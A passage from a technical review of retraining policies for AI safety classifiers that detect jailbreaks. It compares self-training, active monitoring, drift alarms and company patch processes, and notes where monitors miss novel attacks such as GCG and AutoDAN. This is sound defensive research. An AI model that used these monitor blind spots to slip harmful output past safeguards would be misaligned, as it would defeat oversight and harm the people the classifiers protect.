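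The classifier's scores might give an earlier warning. Piet and colleagues found that its confidence in each day's hardest jailbreaks declined gradually. But they used the true labels to identify those jailbreaks, and did not test whether a change detector could have picked up the decline without labels.

### Retraining on the classifier's own labels

Security researchers had already used regular retraining against Android malware, but it usually requires people to label new examples. Piet and colleagues tried to avoid that cost with self-training, which works as follows:

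1. People label the first month of prompts, and the team trains a classifier on them.
2. The classifier labels every prompt that arrives in the following week.
3. The team adds those prompts to the training set and treats the classifier's labels as correct.
4. They train a new classifier on all the data so far, use it for the next week, and return to step 2.

Retraining a detector on its own labels can work if new jailbreaks resemble old ones. If a reworded template scores lower than the original but still above the threshold, it enters the training set as a jailbreak. The next classifier gives that wording a higher score and can recognise a further variation that the first would have missed.

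The table shows the share of jailbreaks that each classifier caught over the nine months after the initial training.

| Policy | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrain weekly on true labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrain weekly on the classifier's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter setting, the fixed classifier missed 4.2% of jailbreaks and the retrained ones missed 0.3%. Across ten random seeds, the uncertainty was two percentage points for the fixed classifier and less than 0.1 for the retrained ones, so the difference is larger than chance would explain. The version with true labels is only a benchmark because it assumes that people label every prompt, which the team considers infeasible.

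An operator might not get exactly these results. Holding the false positive rate at 0.1% requires knowing which test prompts are harmless, but in live use the operator has to set the threshold in advance. A 0.1% rate also allows only about 20 false positives across all the harmless requests in the dataset.

### When the interval matters

With a month of human labels to start from, monthly self-training did as well as weekly. In the final month of data, at a 0.1% false positive rate, both caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 94.5% for the fixed classifier. A month contains only a few hundred jailbreaks, so 99.7% corresponds to about one miss, and a small advantage for weekly retraining wouldn't show up.

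The interval had more effect when the team started with a single week of human labels. The self-trained classifier could then no longer reach a false positive rate of 0.1%, so the comparison uses 0.3%:

| Labels used for retraining | Every week | Every month | Every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| The classifier's own labels | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95.5% |

The classifier that was never retrained caught 95.5% of jailbreaks, so self-training every two months brought no improvement. At a 1% false positive rate, self-training did worse than no retraining at every interval, catching between 96.3% and 97.5% of jailbreaks compared with 98.0%.

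A likely reason is that self-training preserves mistakes. A classifier that has seen only a week of examples mislabels more of the new prompts, and those errors stay in the training set. A longer interval makes this worse, because an outdated classifier has to label two months of new prompts before the next retraining. Training on true labels avoids this problem, however old the classifier is.

The team ran each interval test only once. The 1.7-percentage-point gap between weekly and monthly self-training is smaller than the uncertainty they found for the fixed classifier in the main experiment. The difference between training on true labels and training on the classifier's own labels is more convincing, because it appears at every interval and at both settings.

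Self-training also got worse when the team tried to save computing time by retraining on only the half of the data that the classifier was least sure about. Detection at a 1% false positive rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the fixed classifier. The classifier is most likely to mislabel the prompts it is unsure about, which makes them a good choice for human review, as in DriftGuard, but a poor one for self-training.

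Another test is more worrying for operators who use probes. The team froze the Llama model and trained only a small classification layer on top of it, much like a probe. Without retraining, this detector caught 96.4% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate. Weekly retraining on true labels raised that to 99.9%, but self-training lowered it to 95.6%. For TinyLlama, a smaller language model that the team retrained in full, self-training raised the detection rate from 93.5% to 94.6%, and true labels raised it to 99.7%. Whether self-training helps therefore depends on the model as well as the schedule.

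### How much a faster response could gain

These results limit how much a change detector could have helped. Suppose the fixed classifier's false negative rate rose steadily, by about 0.6 percentage points a month, and each retraining fully repaired it. The false negative rate would then average about 0.3 points higher with monthly retraining than with a classifier that was always up to date, and about 0.07 points higher with weekly retraining. At the hypothetical service, switching from monthly to weekly retraining would prevent one miss every four or five days. A perfect change detector that triggered an update the moment anything changed could do only slightly better than the weekly schedule.

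The result with true labels fits this estimate, since it was nearly the same with retraining every week as with retraining every two months. When drift is this slow, alarms would be more useful for skipping unneeded updates than for triggering earlier ones. However, average rates can hide a bad week. If a new template spreads quickly and the classifier misses it, the classifier will keep missing it for about two weeks on average under a monthly schedule, even if this hardly affects the nine-month figure.

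### Attacks unlike anything in the training data

Self-training depends on the classifier recognising most new jailbreaks when they first appear. To see what happens when it doesn't, Piet and colleagues tested it on two kinds of attack that are not in the dataset, GCG and AutoDAN. In both, software searches for text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. They made 1,200 GCG prompts and 1,600 AutoDAN prompts, and about three quarters of each set got a harmful answer from the open model Mistral-7B. The self-trained classifier caught 14% of the successful GCG prompts and 10% of the successful AutoDAN prompts.

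The team did not test continued retraining with these attacks in the stream, but the procedure suggests that if 100 such prompts arrived in a week, around 90 would enter the training set labelled harmless. The next classifier would learn from those labels, so retraining more often could make detection worse.

Self-training adapts well to slow change but fails when the change is sudden. Change detectors have almost the opposite weakness, so the two methods could complement each other, as long as an alarm does not trigger another round of self-training.

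### Active monitoring

Piet and colleagues propose a second method, active monitoring, that tests what a suspicious prompt does instead of how it looks. A moderation tool first checks the model's answer, and the process continues only if the answer seems harmful. A language model then separates the prompt into a template and a harmful request. Finally, the system puts ten other harmful requests into the template, one at a time, and sends the results to a test model. Each request covers a different kind of harm, and the test model would normally refuse it. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system classifies the prompt as a jailbreak.

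The last step rules out prompts that drew a harmful answer for some other reason. For example, a long role-play story may lead the model to ignore each new request and continue the same violent scene. All ten answers would then contain the same kind of harm, so the prompt would not count.

On the main dataset, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, with a 1% false positive rate. The self-trained classifier did better, but active monitoring needs no training and its performance stayed steady over the ten months. It did much better than the classifier on the unfamiliar attacks, catching 79% of the GCG prompts that produced harmful answers and 51% of the AutoDAN ones. Most of the failures came from the second step, because the language model had trouble separating the template from the request when part of the prompt was nonsense.

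Active monitoring begins only after the model has given a harmful answer, so it cannot prevent the first one. It also misses jailbreaks whose output the moderation tool classifies as harmless. Piet and colleagues acknowledge that its 1% false positive rate would be too high for automatic retraining. At the hypothetical service, it would flag about 100 harmless items a day.

Human reviewers, however, could check 100 items a day chosen by active monitoring. If the silent jailbreak brought 50 harmful items a day and all of them worked, the reviewers would find about 25 to 40 of them, going by active monitoring's results on the two unfamiliar attacks. With 100 random audits a day, they would find one every two days. They could add the confirmed jailbreaks to the next training set with correct labels, which self-training cannot do. A change detector could also track the number of confirmed jailbreaks,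 which reflects the classifier's misses much more closely than the flag rate does.

### The case for a calendar

Scheduled retraining needs no reference traffic, allowance or alarm threshold, and staff know when the next update is due. It can also correct drift that is too gradual to trigger an alarm. In this dataset, scheduled retraining kept the false negative rate near 0.3% without anyone having to detect a rise first.

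Scheduled retraining still has drawbacks that the experiment left out. Each retraining used all the data collected so far, so the training set grew every week. The hypothetical service would collect more than 3.6 million items in a year, and Piet and colleagues expect this growth to become a problem over longer periods. They also measured each new classifier's overall detection rate but did not check whether it had lost any other ability that its predecessor had.

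The evidence is narrow because it comes from one dataset of jailbreaks from 2023, when people could find reusable templates on a public website. Attackers who know that a classifier is in place may change their methods faster and more abruptly. The experiment also did not test using a change detector to decide when to retrain. It therefore shows that retraining on a schedule works better than not retraining, but not that it works better than retraining when a detector finds a change.

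### When AI companies update their classifiers

Anthropic and OpenAI describe updating their safeguards in terms of triggers and response times, not a fixed retraining interval. The usual trigger is a jailbreak that someone has found rather than a statistical alarm.

According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic aims to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks of a jailbreak's discovery, depending on the threat. Adjusting a classifier often takes 1 to 10 days, while a new kind of defence may take weeks to months, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The company learns of jailbreaks by offering rewards of up to $26,000 for reports, using vendors who watch forums and black markets, and checking traffic afterwards with slower but more accurate classifiers.

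To retrain, Anthropic has a language model write many variations of a reported jailbreak and uses them as training data. It tested this on about 16,000 prompts from people hired or invited to attack an earlier system, splitting the prompts into two halves by date. Training on variations of the first half reduced the success rate of attacks in the second half from 11% to 0.53%. As in the 2023 data, later attacks evidently had much in common with earlier ones. But the later attackers had not faced the updated classifier, so they could not have adapted to it.

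Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but deploying it can take days more. The delay in this case comes mainly from the release process, and computing time would not rule out a weekly schedule. However, the update also raised the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. A fixed weekly schedule would need to include a way to catch such regressions.

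Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company retrained a classifier after researchers at Amazon reported a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. The work took about two weeks, during which the model was offline because of a US government order. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

The second update, by contrast, was meant to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic had launched the same model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that many of them were harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, producing new training data and retraining it. In tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. A change detector would not have prompted this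 update, because the false positives had been there since launch.

How fast Anthropic responds to a jailbreak depends on how dangerous it is. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft five-level severity scale, based on what a jailbreak lets an attacker do, how many tasks it works for, and how easy it is to find and use. The company proposes to start work on the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. A false negative rate like the one Piet and colleagues measured counts every missed jailbreak equally, so it can't show when an update is this urgent.

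OpenAI describes a similar process for the biology safeguards of ChatGPT agent, which it released in 2025. Reports of jailbreaks come from social media, a reward programme and production traffic. A team checks that the jailbreak works and that the safeguards missed it, then repairs the safeguards and considers whether a model needs retraining. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press as ways the company may learn of a safety incident.

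OpenAI's team holds "routine" reviews of the vulnerabilities it has found, and Anthropic reassesses its safeguards as a whole at least once a year. These scheduled checks may or may not lead to retraining.

Responding to reports of public jailbreaks has a clear advantage over waiting for a scheduled retraining. Anthropic expects that highly effective public jailbreaks covering a whole dangerous subject will be available for at most one day in every five to ten. If one appeared every 50 days and took five days to fix, such a jailbreak would be available one day in ten. A monthly schedule would add an average wait of 15 days before the repair began, and that wait alone would make one available three days in ten. But the faster response depends on someone finding and reporting the jailbreak. Anthropic considers it unlikely that an attacker could keep an effective one private for long, because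 many other people are searching for the same weaknesses.

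## Experiments that compare schedules with alarms

Piet and colleagues tested retraining schedules for a jailbreak detector, but not alarms. The experiments that compare the two come from outside AI safety, in areas such as malware, loan defaults and requests to voice assistants. They can still show how each policy tends to fail.

### A limited number of retrainings

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) reports 3,933 simulated runs. In each run, a classifier processes a stream of items and receives the correct label right after each prediction. The budget is 5, 10 or 20 retrainings for a stream of 10,000 items. In the main runs, the new model replaces the old one 11, 105 or 520 items after the decision to retrain, and no other retraining can start in the meantime.

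At 100 audits a day, collecting 10,000 labelled items would take 100 days. The budgets would then allow one retraining every 5 to 20 days, and the longest of these latencies would be about five days.

The classifier is linear, meaning it multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. A similar rule determines the correct labels in the artificial streams, and that rule changes halfway through. The change is abrupt, gradual (spread over 1,000 items) or recurring (the old and new rules alternate every 1,000 items).

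Dasari compared two kinds of alarm with a schedule that spreads the budget evenly. One alarm triggers retraining when the error rate over the last 200 items exceeds 27%. The other uses ADWIN, which compares older and newer errors. The table gives the average accuracy after the change for models that stay frozen between retrainings.

| Policy | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
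| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule beat ADWIN by 9.0 percentage points under abrupt drift and 16.0 under gradual drift, and both differences were statistically significant. Under recurring drift, the alarms did better because they tend to go off soon after each switch, while a schedule matches the switches only by chance. But the error threshold's lead of 4.1 points was not significant, and ADWIN's lead was smaller.

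The schedule also had the highest average accuracy on both of Dasari's real datasets, although there were only three streams from each. On network-intrusion records with an abrupt change, the schedule reached 88.4% and ADWIN 61.8%. On loan defaults, across all kinds of drift, the schedule reached 70.4%, ADWIN 69.2% and the error threshold 66.7%.

When the model also adjusted its weights slightly after every labelled item, none of 54 comparisons between policies, including those with never retraining, showed a difference large enough to matter in practice. An operator could update a linear probe in this way, but only from audited items. Each audit would also put a slightly different monitor into service, with no time to test it.

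### How the alarms failed

The error threshold usually used up its retraining budget too early. At the lowest latency, it triggered an average of 11.7 retrainings before the change, equal to the average budget, and none after it.

The 27% threshold was too close to normal variation. Dasari measured an average error rate of 23.8% before the change. At that rate, the share of errors in 200 items typically varies by about three points, so it would exceed 27% by chance about 13% of the time. Dasari had tuned the threshold, but it behaved very differently from one stream to the next. In an early test with a budget of five retrainings, all five happened before the change on two streams and after it on a third.

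One remedy is to wait for repeated evidence. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) includes a rule to retrain only after a drift measure has stayed above its threshold for three windows in a row. If each window had an independent 13% chance of crossing the threshold by luck, the chance of three in a row would be about 0.2%.

ADWIN had the opposite problem, using only 30% of its budget when models were frozen and drift was gradual. This is probably largely because Dasari limited ADWIN's window to 500 items. Under the simplest version of ADWIN's formula, the error rates in the two halves of such a window must differ by 23.5 percentage points to raise an alarm. If the error rate climbs from 24% to 51% over 1,000 items, the halves differ by only about 7 points at any time. A longer window would have made the climb easier to detect.

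Latency also prevented some retrainings. With a budget of 20, retraining was scheduled every 500 items, but at the highest latency each retraining took 520 items to complete. Every other retraining was therefore skipped, leaving only about ten. In the same way, a weekly schedule becomes fortnightly if the release process takes eight days. High latency lowered the schedule's accuracy by less than one point under abrupt and gradual drift. ADWIN missed more opportunities to retrain, and the share of the budget it used fell to 23%.

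High latency helped the error threshold. Its accuracy after an abrupt change rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, slightly above the schedule's average, because the forced wait kept it from using all its retrainings early. A minimum gap between retrainings might therefore have fixed most of its problem.

### False alarms on fraud data

Dasari also considered a fraud-detection dataset of 590,000 transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Statistical tests showed a clear shift in 190 of its 428 input features, but the classifier did not consistently become less accurate. A detector monitoring those features could have raised an alarm when the classifier needed no repair.

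ADWIN monitored the errors instead, and still used up its budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 settings. Dasari dropped the dataset from the main experiment and says the errors were volatile because fraud is rare. Rarity alone probably doesn't explain the false alarms, because ADWIN's limit on them holds even for rare errors, as long as the errors are independent. The errors may have come in bursts. Retraining may also have caused some of the alarms. Every 500 transactions contain only about 17 frauds, so a model trained on a short recent stretch could have a noticeably different error rate from the previous model.

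Both problems could affect a misuse classifier. One persistent attacker can produce a burst of misses, and harmful items are even rarer in the hypothetical service than fraud is in this dataset.

### How far these results count against alarms

Dasari's design favours the schedule in some ways. Every artificial stream changes at its midpoint, so the schedule always has about half its budget left when the change comes. If a stream never changed, the schedule would use its whole budget for no benefit. The main measure, accuracy after the change, also doesn't count the retrainings that ADWIN saves. And the budget is a hard limit, whereas an operator who had used up the year's retrainings by March could probably pay for another in an emergency.

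Immediate labels, however, favour the alarms, and Dasari expects the alarms to perform worse when labels are delayed. The changes are also much larger than most changes in a safety monitor's error rate. A detector that struggles with a rise from 24% to 51% would be little use for detecting a rise from 1% to 3%.

The experiment did not include CUSUM or Page-Hinkley. By the formula ln γ / I, a CUSUM designed for a rise from 24% to 51%, and set to average at least 10,000 items between false alarms, would need about 55 labelled items to detect the rise. The most frequent schedule retrained every 500 items. But an alarm that early would leave few new examples for retraining, as in the audit example.

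The results are therefore good evidence against using a poorly calibrated alarm to allocate a limited budget, but they provide much less evidence about a detector with a known average run length.

### Malware that changes over the years

Results for alarms were more favourable in two studies of Android malware. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, Mishra and Stamp (2025) sorted samples from five malware families by date and divided them into batches of 50. They trained classifiers to tell the families apart and compared three policies: training once, retraining on every batch, and retraining only after an alarm.

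The detector needs no labels. It groups the samples in two neighbouring batches into clusters and measures how well separated the clusters are. It raises an alarm if this measure differs by more than 0.05 from its value for the previous pair of batches. Retraining on alarms gave an average accuracy within about 1% of retraining on every batch, and it required training 256 models instead of 423, or 39% fewer. The reduction ranged from 31% for one family to 49% for another.

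*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) tests the same clustering method and two others on the same collection. One of the others learns the boundary of normal data and counts the samples that fall outside it. The second uses the maximum mean discrepancy to compare neighbouring batches. The table shows the results for a small neural network.

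| Policy | Accuracy | Share of batches that led to retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Train once | 82.5% | None |
| Retrain on every batch | 96.7% | All |
| Alarm: samples outside the boundary | 94.9% | Under 35% |
| Alarm: clustering | 94.8% | Under 42% |
| Alarm: maximum mean discrepancy | 93.8% | Under 31% |

The alarms avoided most of the retraining, but accuracy fell from 96.7% to 94.9%, so the error rate rose by about half, from 3.3% to 5.1%. For a safety monitor, that increase could outweigh the benefit of retraining less often.

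These accuracies are also optimistic. Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned the classifiers on the test samples because they had too few samples for a separate tuning set, and they describe the results as an upper bound. They also chose the detectors' settings after seeing which gave the best combinations of accuracy and saving, whereas an operator has to choose the settings in advance.

Neither study compared the alarms with a less frequent schedule. Retraining on every third batch would save about as much as the best detectors, and it might be just as accurate. To show that alarms come at good times to retrain, an experiment must compare them with a schedule that has the same number of retrainings. *RCCDA* (2025) makes this kind of comparison. It proposes a way to update models within a fixed budget and tests it against retraining at fixed intervals and at random times, all at the same average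 rate.

### When the classifier matters more

*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) also questions whether alarms come at good times to retrain. It cites earlier benchmarks in which detectors that raised more alarms tended to do better, up to a point. Frequent alarms keep a model trained on recent data, which can help even if the alarms don't correspond to real changes. Better accuracy after adding a detector therefore doesn't prove that the detector detected real changes.

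One study tested 22 methods on 11 data streams, including electricity prices, weather and insect sensors. Some methods paired a simple classifier with a change detector such as DDM or ADWIN and restarted the classifier after each alarm. Others restarted it at fixed intervals. The study also tested random forests, which combine many decision trees.

The type of classifier had the largest effect. With naive Bayes, one of the simple classifiers, the median rank across the streams was 17 without adaptation, 12 with regular restarts, and between 9 and 16 with a detector. An ordinary random forest, regularly retrained on all the data so far, had a median rank of 3 without a detector. Retraining still mattered, since a forest trained once on the first 100 items had a median rank of only 14.

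A forest with built-in drift detection performed best, with a median rank of 2, but it had the advantage of updating after every item. When Gower-Winter and colleagues let it update only as often as the ordinary forests, its accuracy on electricity prices fell from 88.3% to 81.1%. A forest retrained regularly on only the most recent data reached 81.9%.

These tests treated retraining as free, and in most streams the monitor could be retrained every 50 items. At 100 audits a day, that would allow up to two new monitors a day. The tests also used default settings for every method, so tuning might have helped the detectors. Even so, an operator with a weak monitor may gain more from a better model than from a better retraining policy.

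### A test with Page-Hinkley and a price on retraining

The experiment closest to a safety monitor's situation is in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* by Brom and Weigang (2026). They used Laya, an open model that chooses between options described in text, to work out what people want from short requests. Laya acts alone when its confidence is above a threshold, and people review the rest. The aim is for at least 95% of the decisions it makes alone to be correct.

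People also audit a random 5% of those decisions, about 25 for every 500 items, and the change detectors track only these audits. Each stream has 9,000 items, with a change between items 3,000 and 5,000. In one set of streams new topics appear, in another the language switches from Portuguese to English, and in a third two pairs of labels swap meanings. New topics lowered the accuracy of Laya's own decisions by 6.0 points and swapping labels lowered it by 9.5, but the switch to English did not lower it.

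The table gives the average cost per item. A wrong automatic decision costs 10, each human review costs 1, and retraining is free.

| Policy | New topics | New language | Swapped labels | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain every 3,000 items | 0.720 | 0.466 | 0.806 | 0.482 |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.815 | 0.428 | 0.843 | 0.476 |
| ADWIN | 0.795 | 0.427 | 0.883 | 0.475 |
| DDM | 0.843 | 0.448 | 0.838 | 0.500 |
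| Brom and Weigang's alarm | 0.764 | 0.402 | 0.825 | 0.433 |
| Reset the threshold every 500 items | 0.668 | 0.413 | 0.773 | 0.442 |
| Never retrain | 0.920 | 0.427 | 0.883 | 0.475 |

The schedule had a lower cost than every retraining alarm when the change was harmful, but Page-Hinkley had a lower cost than the schedule when the change was harmless or absent. When nothing changed, Page-Hinkley retrained 0.2 times per stream, compared with three times for the schedule.

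Brom and Weigang designed their own alarm to trigger retraining when audits make it very likely that accuracy has fallen below 95%. The alarm failed the test they had set in advance because it cost more than the schedule under both harmful changes. But if each retraining cost as much as 50 reviews, the data no longer showed a clear difference under those changes, and the alarm cost less in the other two cases.

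The same penalty per retraining would still leave Page-Hinkley behind the schedule. Page-Hinkley retrained about once per stream after a harmful change, about two fewer retrainings than the schedule. Based on the averages in the table, the penalty would have to equal about 475 reviews per retraining for Page-Hinkley to match the schedule on new topics, and about 170 on swapped labels. Penalties that large are plausible for a monitor that needs days of testing before release.

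The alarms did worse than the fixed schedules mainly because they had so few labels. The next scheduled retraining came an average of 2,000 items after the change. Brom and Weigang's alarm first triggered retraining after a median of 1,924 items for new topics and 2,792 for swapped labels, so it was little or no faster than the schedule. ADWIN never triggered retraining after the labels were swapped, and it had at most about 300 audits by the end of the stream.

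Some of the cost differences in the table must come from how the policies set the confidence threshold rather than when they retrain. When nothing changed, neither Brom and Weigang's alarm nor ADWIN triggered any retraining, yet their costs differed by 0.042. Under harmful changes, resetting the threshold every 500 items, without any retraining, had the lowest cost of all. This is also a fixed schedule, but for a much smaller repair than retraining. However, it needed 302 human labels per 1,000 items with new topics and 572 with swapped labels, compared with 110 and 133 for Brom and Weigang's alarm.

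### Retraining only when it pays

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis developed CARA, an algorithm that, unlike drift detectors, takes the cost of retraining into account. It estimates the harm from an outdated model by counting the model's errors on labelled data, giving more weight to errors on items similar to current queries. It retrains the model when this estimate has risen by more than a threshold since the last training. CARA searches past data for the threshold that would have given the lowest total cost.

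One version of CARA uses the same search to choose a fixed interval. In all nine tests, on artificial and real data, that schedule had a lower average cost than either ADWIN or DDM. ADWIN in particular retrained too often. On electricity price data, it retrained an average of 20 times, compared with 2.4 for CARA's threshold version.

This comparison favours CARA because the total cost relies on CARA's own estimate of harm. ADWIN and DDM were more accurate on electricity prices, at 72% and 73% compared with 68% for CARA's threshold version. An operator who cares far more about errors than computing time might prefer ADWIN or DDM.

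Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, instead forecast whether retraining will pay off. They combine the two costs in one formula:

total cost = α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in each period

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every item in a period wrong. Suppose the hypothetical service decides each week whether to retrain, and one retraining costs as much as 1,000 mistakes. The service handles 70,000 items a week, so α is about 0.014. The silent jailbreak raises the error rate by 0.005, so retraining recovers its cost if it prevents those errors for about three weeks.

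The method works as follows:

1. It measures how earlier models performed on data from later periods.
2. A simple regression uses those results to forecast the error rates of the current model and of models not yet trained. The inputs include the age of the model and measures of how far the data have shifted.
3. The method estimates the range of possible total costs if the operator retrains now and if the operator keeps the current model.
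4. It compares a pessimistic estimate for each choice, the 95th percentile, and retrains if that figure is lower for retraining.

The table shows the results on electricity prices when retraining is expensive (α = 0.9) and when it is cheap (α = 0.1).

| Policy | Retrainings, expensive | Total cost, expensive | Retrainings, cheap | Total cost, cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN, 5% setting | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
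| CARA's fixed interval | 1.0 | 3.34 | 1.0 | 2.54 |
| Forecasts | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Perfect foresight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

ADWIN behaved the same way at both retraining prices, while the forecasting method nearly stopped retraining at the higher one. Over a range of prices, forecasting had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, although some of its leads were tiny. ADWIN at this setting also had a lower cost than CARA's fixed interval on six datasets. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis found the opposite ranking of ADWIN and the fixed interval, so neither ranking should be taken as general.

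Forecasting would be hard to apply to a safety monitor. The method needs labels from every period, and it assumes that past performance helps to predict future performance. That may hold for the slow decline that Piet and colleagues measured, but a new jailbreak may have no precedent. Regol and colleagues also weight all mistakes equally in their experiments, whereas missing a request for help with a weapon does far more harm than mistakenly refusing a harmless one.

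*Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) also notes that retraining is not always worthwhile after a detected change. Its trigger learns from recent errors to predict when a model's performance will get worse.

### A schedule with early alarms

An operator can also combine the two policies by retraining on a slow schedule, or sooner if an alarm fires. Dasari suggests this as future work, and the fixed schedule that Vovk and colleagues proposed has the same form.

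The earlier audit example shows the possible benefit. Reviewers label 100 items a day, and a CUSUM with one false alarm every 100 days is used to detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 3%. The table compares this visible shift with one that the audits miss, such as a jailbreak too rare to turn up in random samples. Waiting times exclude retraining latency.

| Policy | Updates a year if nothing changes | Average wait, visible shift | Average wait, hidden shift |
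|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly schedule | 52 | 3.5 days | 3.5 days |
| Monthly schedule | 12 | 15 days | 15 days |
| Alarm only | 4 | 2.7 days | About 100 days, until a false alarm |
| Monthly schedule with alarm | 16 | About 2.7 days | Up to 15 days |

Combining alarms with a monthly schedule responds to visible shifts faster than a weekly schedule does, with less than a third of the updates. For hidden shifts, the wait is no longer than under the monthly schedule alone. The scheduled update still needs examples of the hidden failure, which could come from reported jailbreaks.

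If the budget is limited, the operator should reserve part of it for the schedule. With 20 retrainings a year, for example, 12 could go to monthly updates and 8 to alarms. False alarms could then use up only the 8, and the monthly updates would continue even if the detector never went off. The operator also needs a rule for alarms that arrive while a new monitor is being prepared. In Dasari's simulation, these alarms could not start another retraining, but an operator could record them and check whether the problem is still there once the new monitor is in service.

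## What to do after an alarm: audit, repair or retrain

An early alarm is useful only if the operator's response improves the monitor. Dasari points out that a proven change is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify retraining. Before retraining, the operator needs to know what changed and whether a smaller repair would be enough.

### Four possible responses

| Response | What it can repair | What it takes |
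|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Faults outside the monitor, such as software that cuts off prompts | Reviewers' time and an audit |
| Move the flagging threshold | Scores that still rank harmful items above harmless ones | Enough labels to choose a new threshold |
| Refit a small layer | Misses that the classifier's internal state could have revealed | Hundreds of labels |
| Fine-tune the classifier | Misses that a small layer cannot correct | More labels, computing time and testing |

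*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) assigns costs to such responses for a model that assesses loans: 0 for doing nothing, 1 for recalibrating the model's probabilities, 5 for retraining, and 6 for doing both. Its rule does nothing if the inputs have changed little. After a moderate change it recalibrates if the probabilities have become inaccurate, and after a severe change it retrains. On nine years of loans, one version of the rule cost about 73% less than retraining every year, and the model ranked loans only slightly less well. Rahman and Tabassum picked that version using the same nine years, so an operator who had to choose in advance might save less.

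The silent jailbreak would not trigger this rule, because it makes up only 0.5% of traffic. Recalibration would not help either, because it does not change how requests rank by score. If jailbroken requests score lower than most harmless ones, any threshold low enough to catch them would also flag most harmless traffic.

*What Changed?* bases the response on the kind of change instead of its size. It recommends retraining if the correct labels have changed, and keeping the model if only the inputs have. In its tests, retraining after a rule change raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%. After a change in the inputs alone, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%. But the old model still handled those inputs correctly. A new jailbreak also changes only the inputs, and the monitor may misclassify nearly every input that uses it. The operator therefore has to measure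 the monitor's errors as well as identify the kind of change.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrains after an alarm only if at least 70% of the items in the training window have labels and the model's accuracy has fallen by a set amount. Otherwise it alerts a person. On five streams with a known change, the system retrained before the change only an eighth to a third as often as a policy that retrained on every alarm. But when retraining took few resources, retraining on every alarm did better on four of the five streams. The data were also drifting before the known change, so some of those early retrainings probably helped.

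### Estimating whether a verdict is wrong

Sandoval and Topcu tested a full cycle of alarm, audit and repair on a safety classifier. Their method, Regime-Conditional Verification (RCV), adds a small layer to an existing classifier and repairs that layer first, keeping the classifier unchanged for as long as possible.

The layer consists of two probes, which take in 4,096 numbers from Llama-Guard-3's last layer when it gives its verdict on a prompt and answer. One probe estimates the probability that a "safe" verdict is correct, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. The split makes sense because the two verdicts can be wrong in different ways, the first only by missing harm and the second only by flagging something harmless. Two probes agreed with the operator's policy more often than a single shared probe did in all 60 comparisons.

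Each probe is a logistic regression, a linear classifier that gives a probability. Sandoval and Topcu fit its weights on one set of labelled examples and calibrate its probabilities on another. If an estimate falls below 0.5, RCV reverses the verdict.

On WildGuardMix, a public dataset of prompts and answers, these reversals caught 34.6% of the unsafe items that Llama-Guard-3 had missed. They also lowered the share of safe items blocked from 4.1% to 2.6%. Probes that used only the classifier's score caught 9.9% of the misses.

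Another language model, GPT-5-Nano, produced the labels behind these figures by applying a written policy. The reversals lowered the share of verdicts that matched the dataset's human labels from 95.0% to 94.6%. The policy's added rule about agreeing to help with harmful requests may explain part of the difference. An operator whose labelling model misapplies the policy would train the same mistakes into the probes.

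### Turning the estimates into alarms

RCV counts how many estimates fall below 0.5 and how many fall below 0.95, separately for safe and unsafe verdicts. It reverses a verdict when the estimate is below 0.5. The count below 0.95 responds sooner, because a new attack may lower the probe's estimates without pushing them below 0.5.

Each of the four counts feeds a one-sided CUSUM that detects increases. The normal rates come from 2,000 items without an attack. Because these rates are estimates, Sandoval and Topcu set each CUSUM's break-even rate at a level they are 99% sure exceeds the true normal rate.

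This precaution limits false alarms but hides small attacks. Suppose 10% of safe verdicts normally have an estimate below 0.95. With 2,000 reference items, the break-even rate would be about 11.6%. The silent jailbreak could raise the actual rate to at most 10.5%, so the sum would keep falling back to zero. With 100,000 reference items (ten days of the hypothetical service's traffic), the break-even rate would fall to about 10.2%, which the jailbreak could exceed.

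To set the alarm thresholds, Sandoval and Topcu drew 400 plausible sets of normal rates and simulated ten clean streams of 19,000 items for each set. They accepted thresholds that produced a false alarm in no more than 30% of the 400 groups of ten streams.

### How early the alarms came

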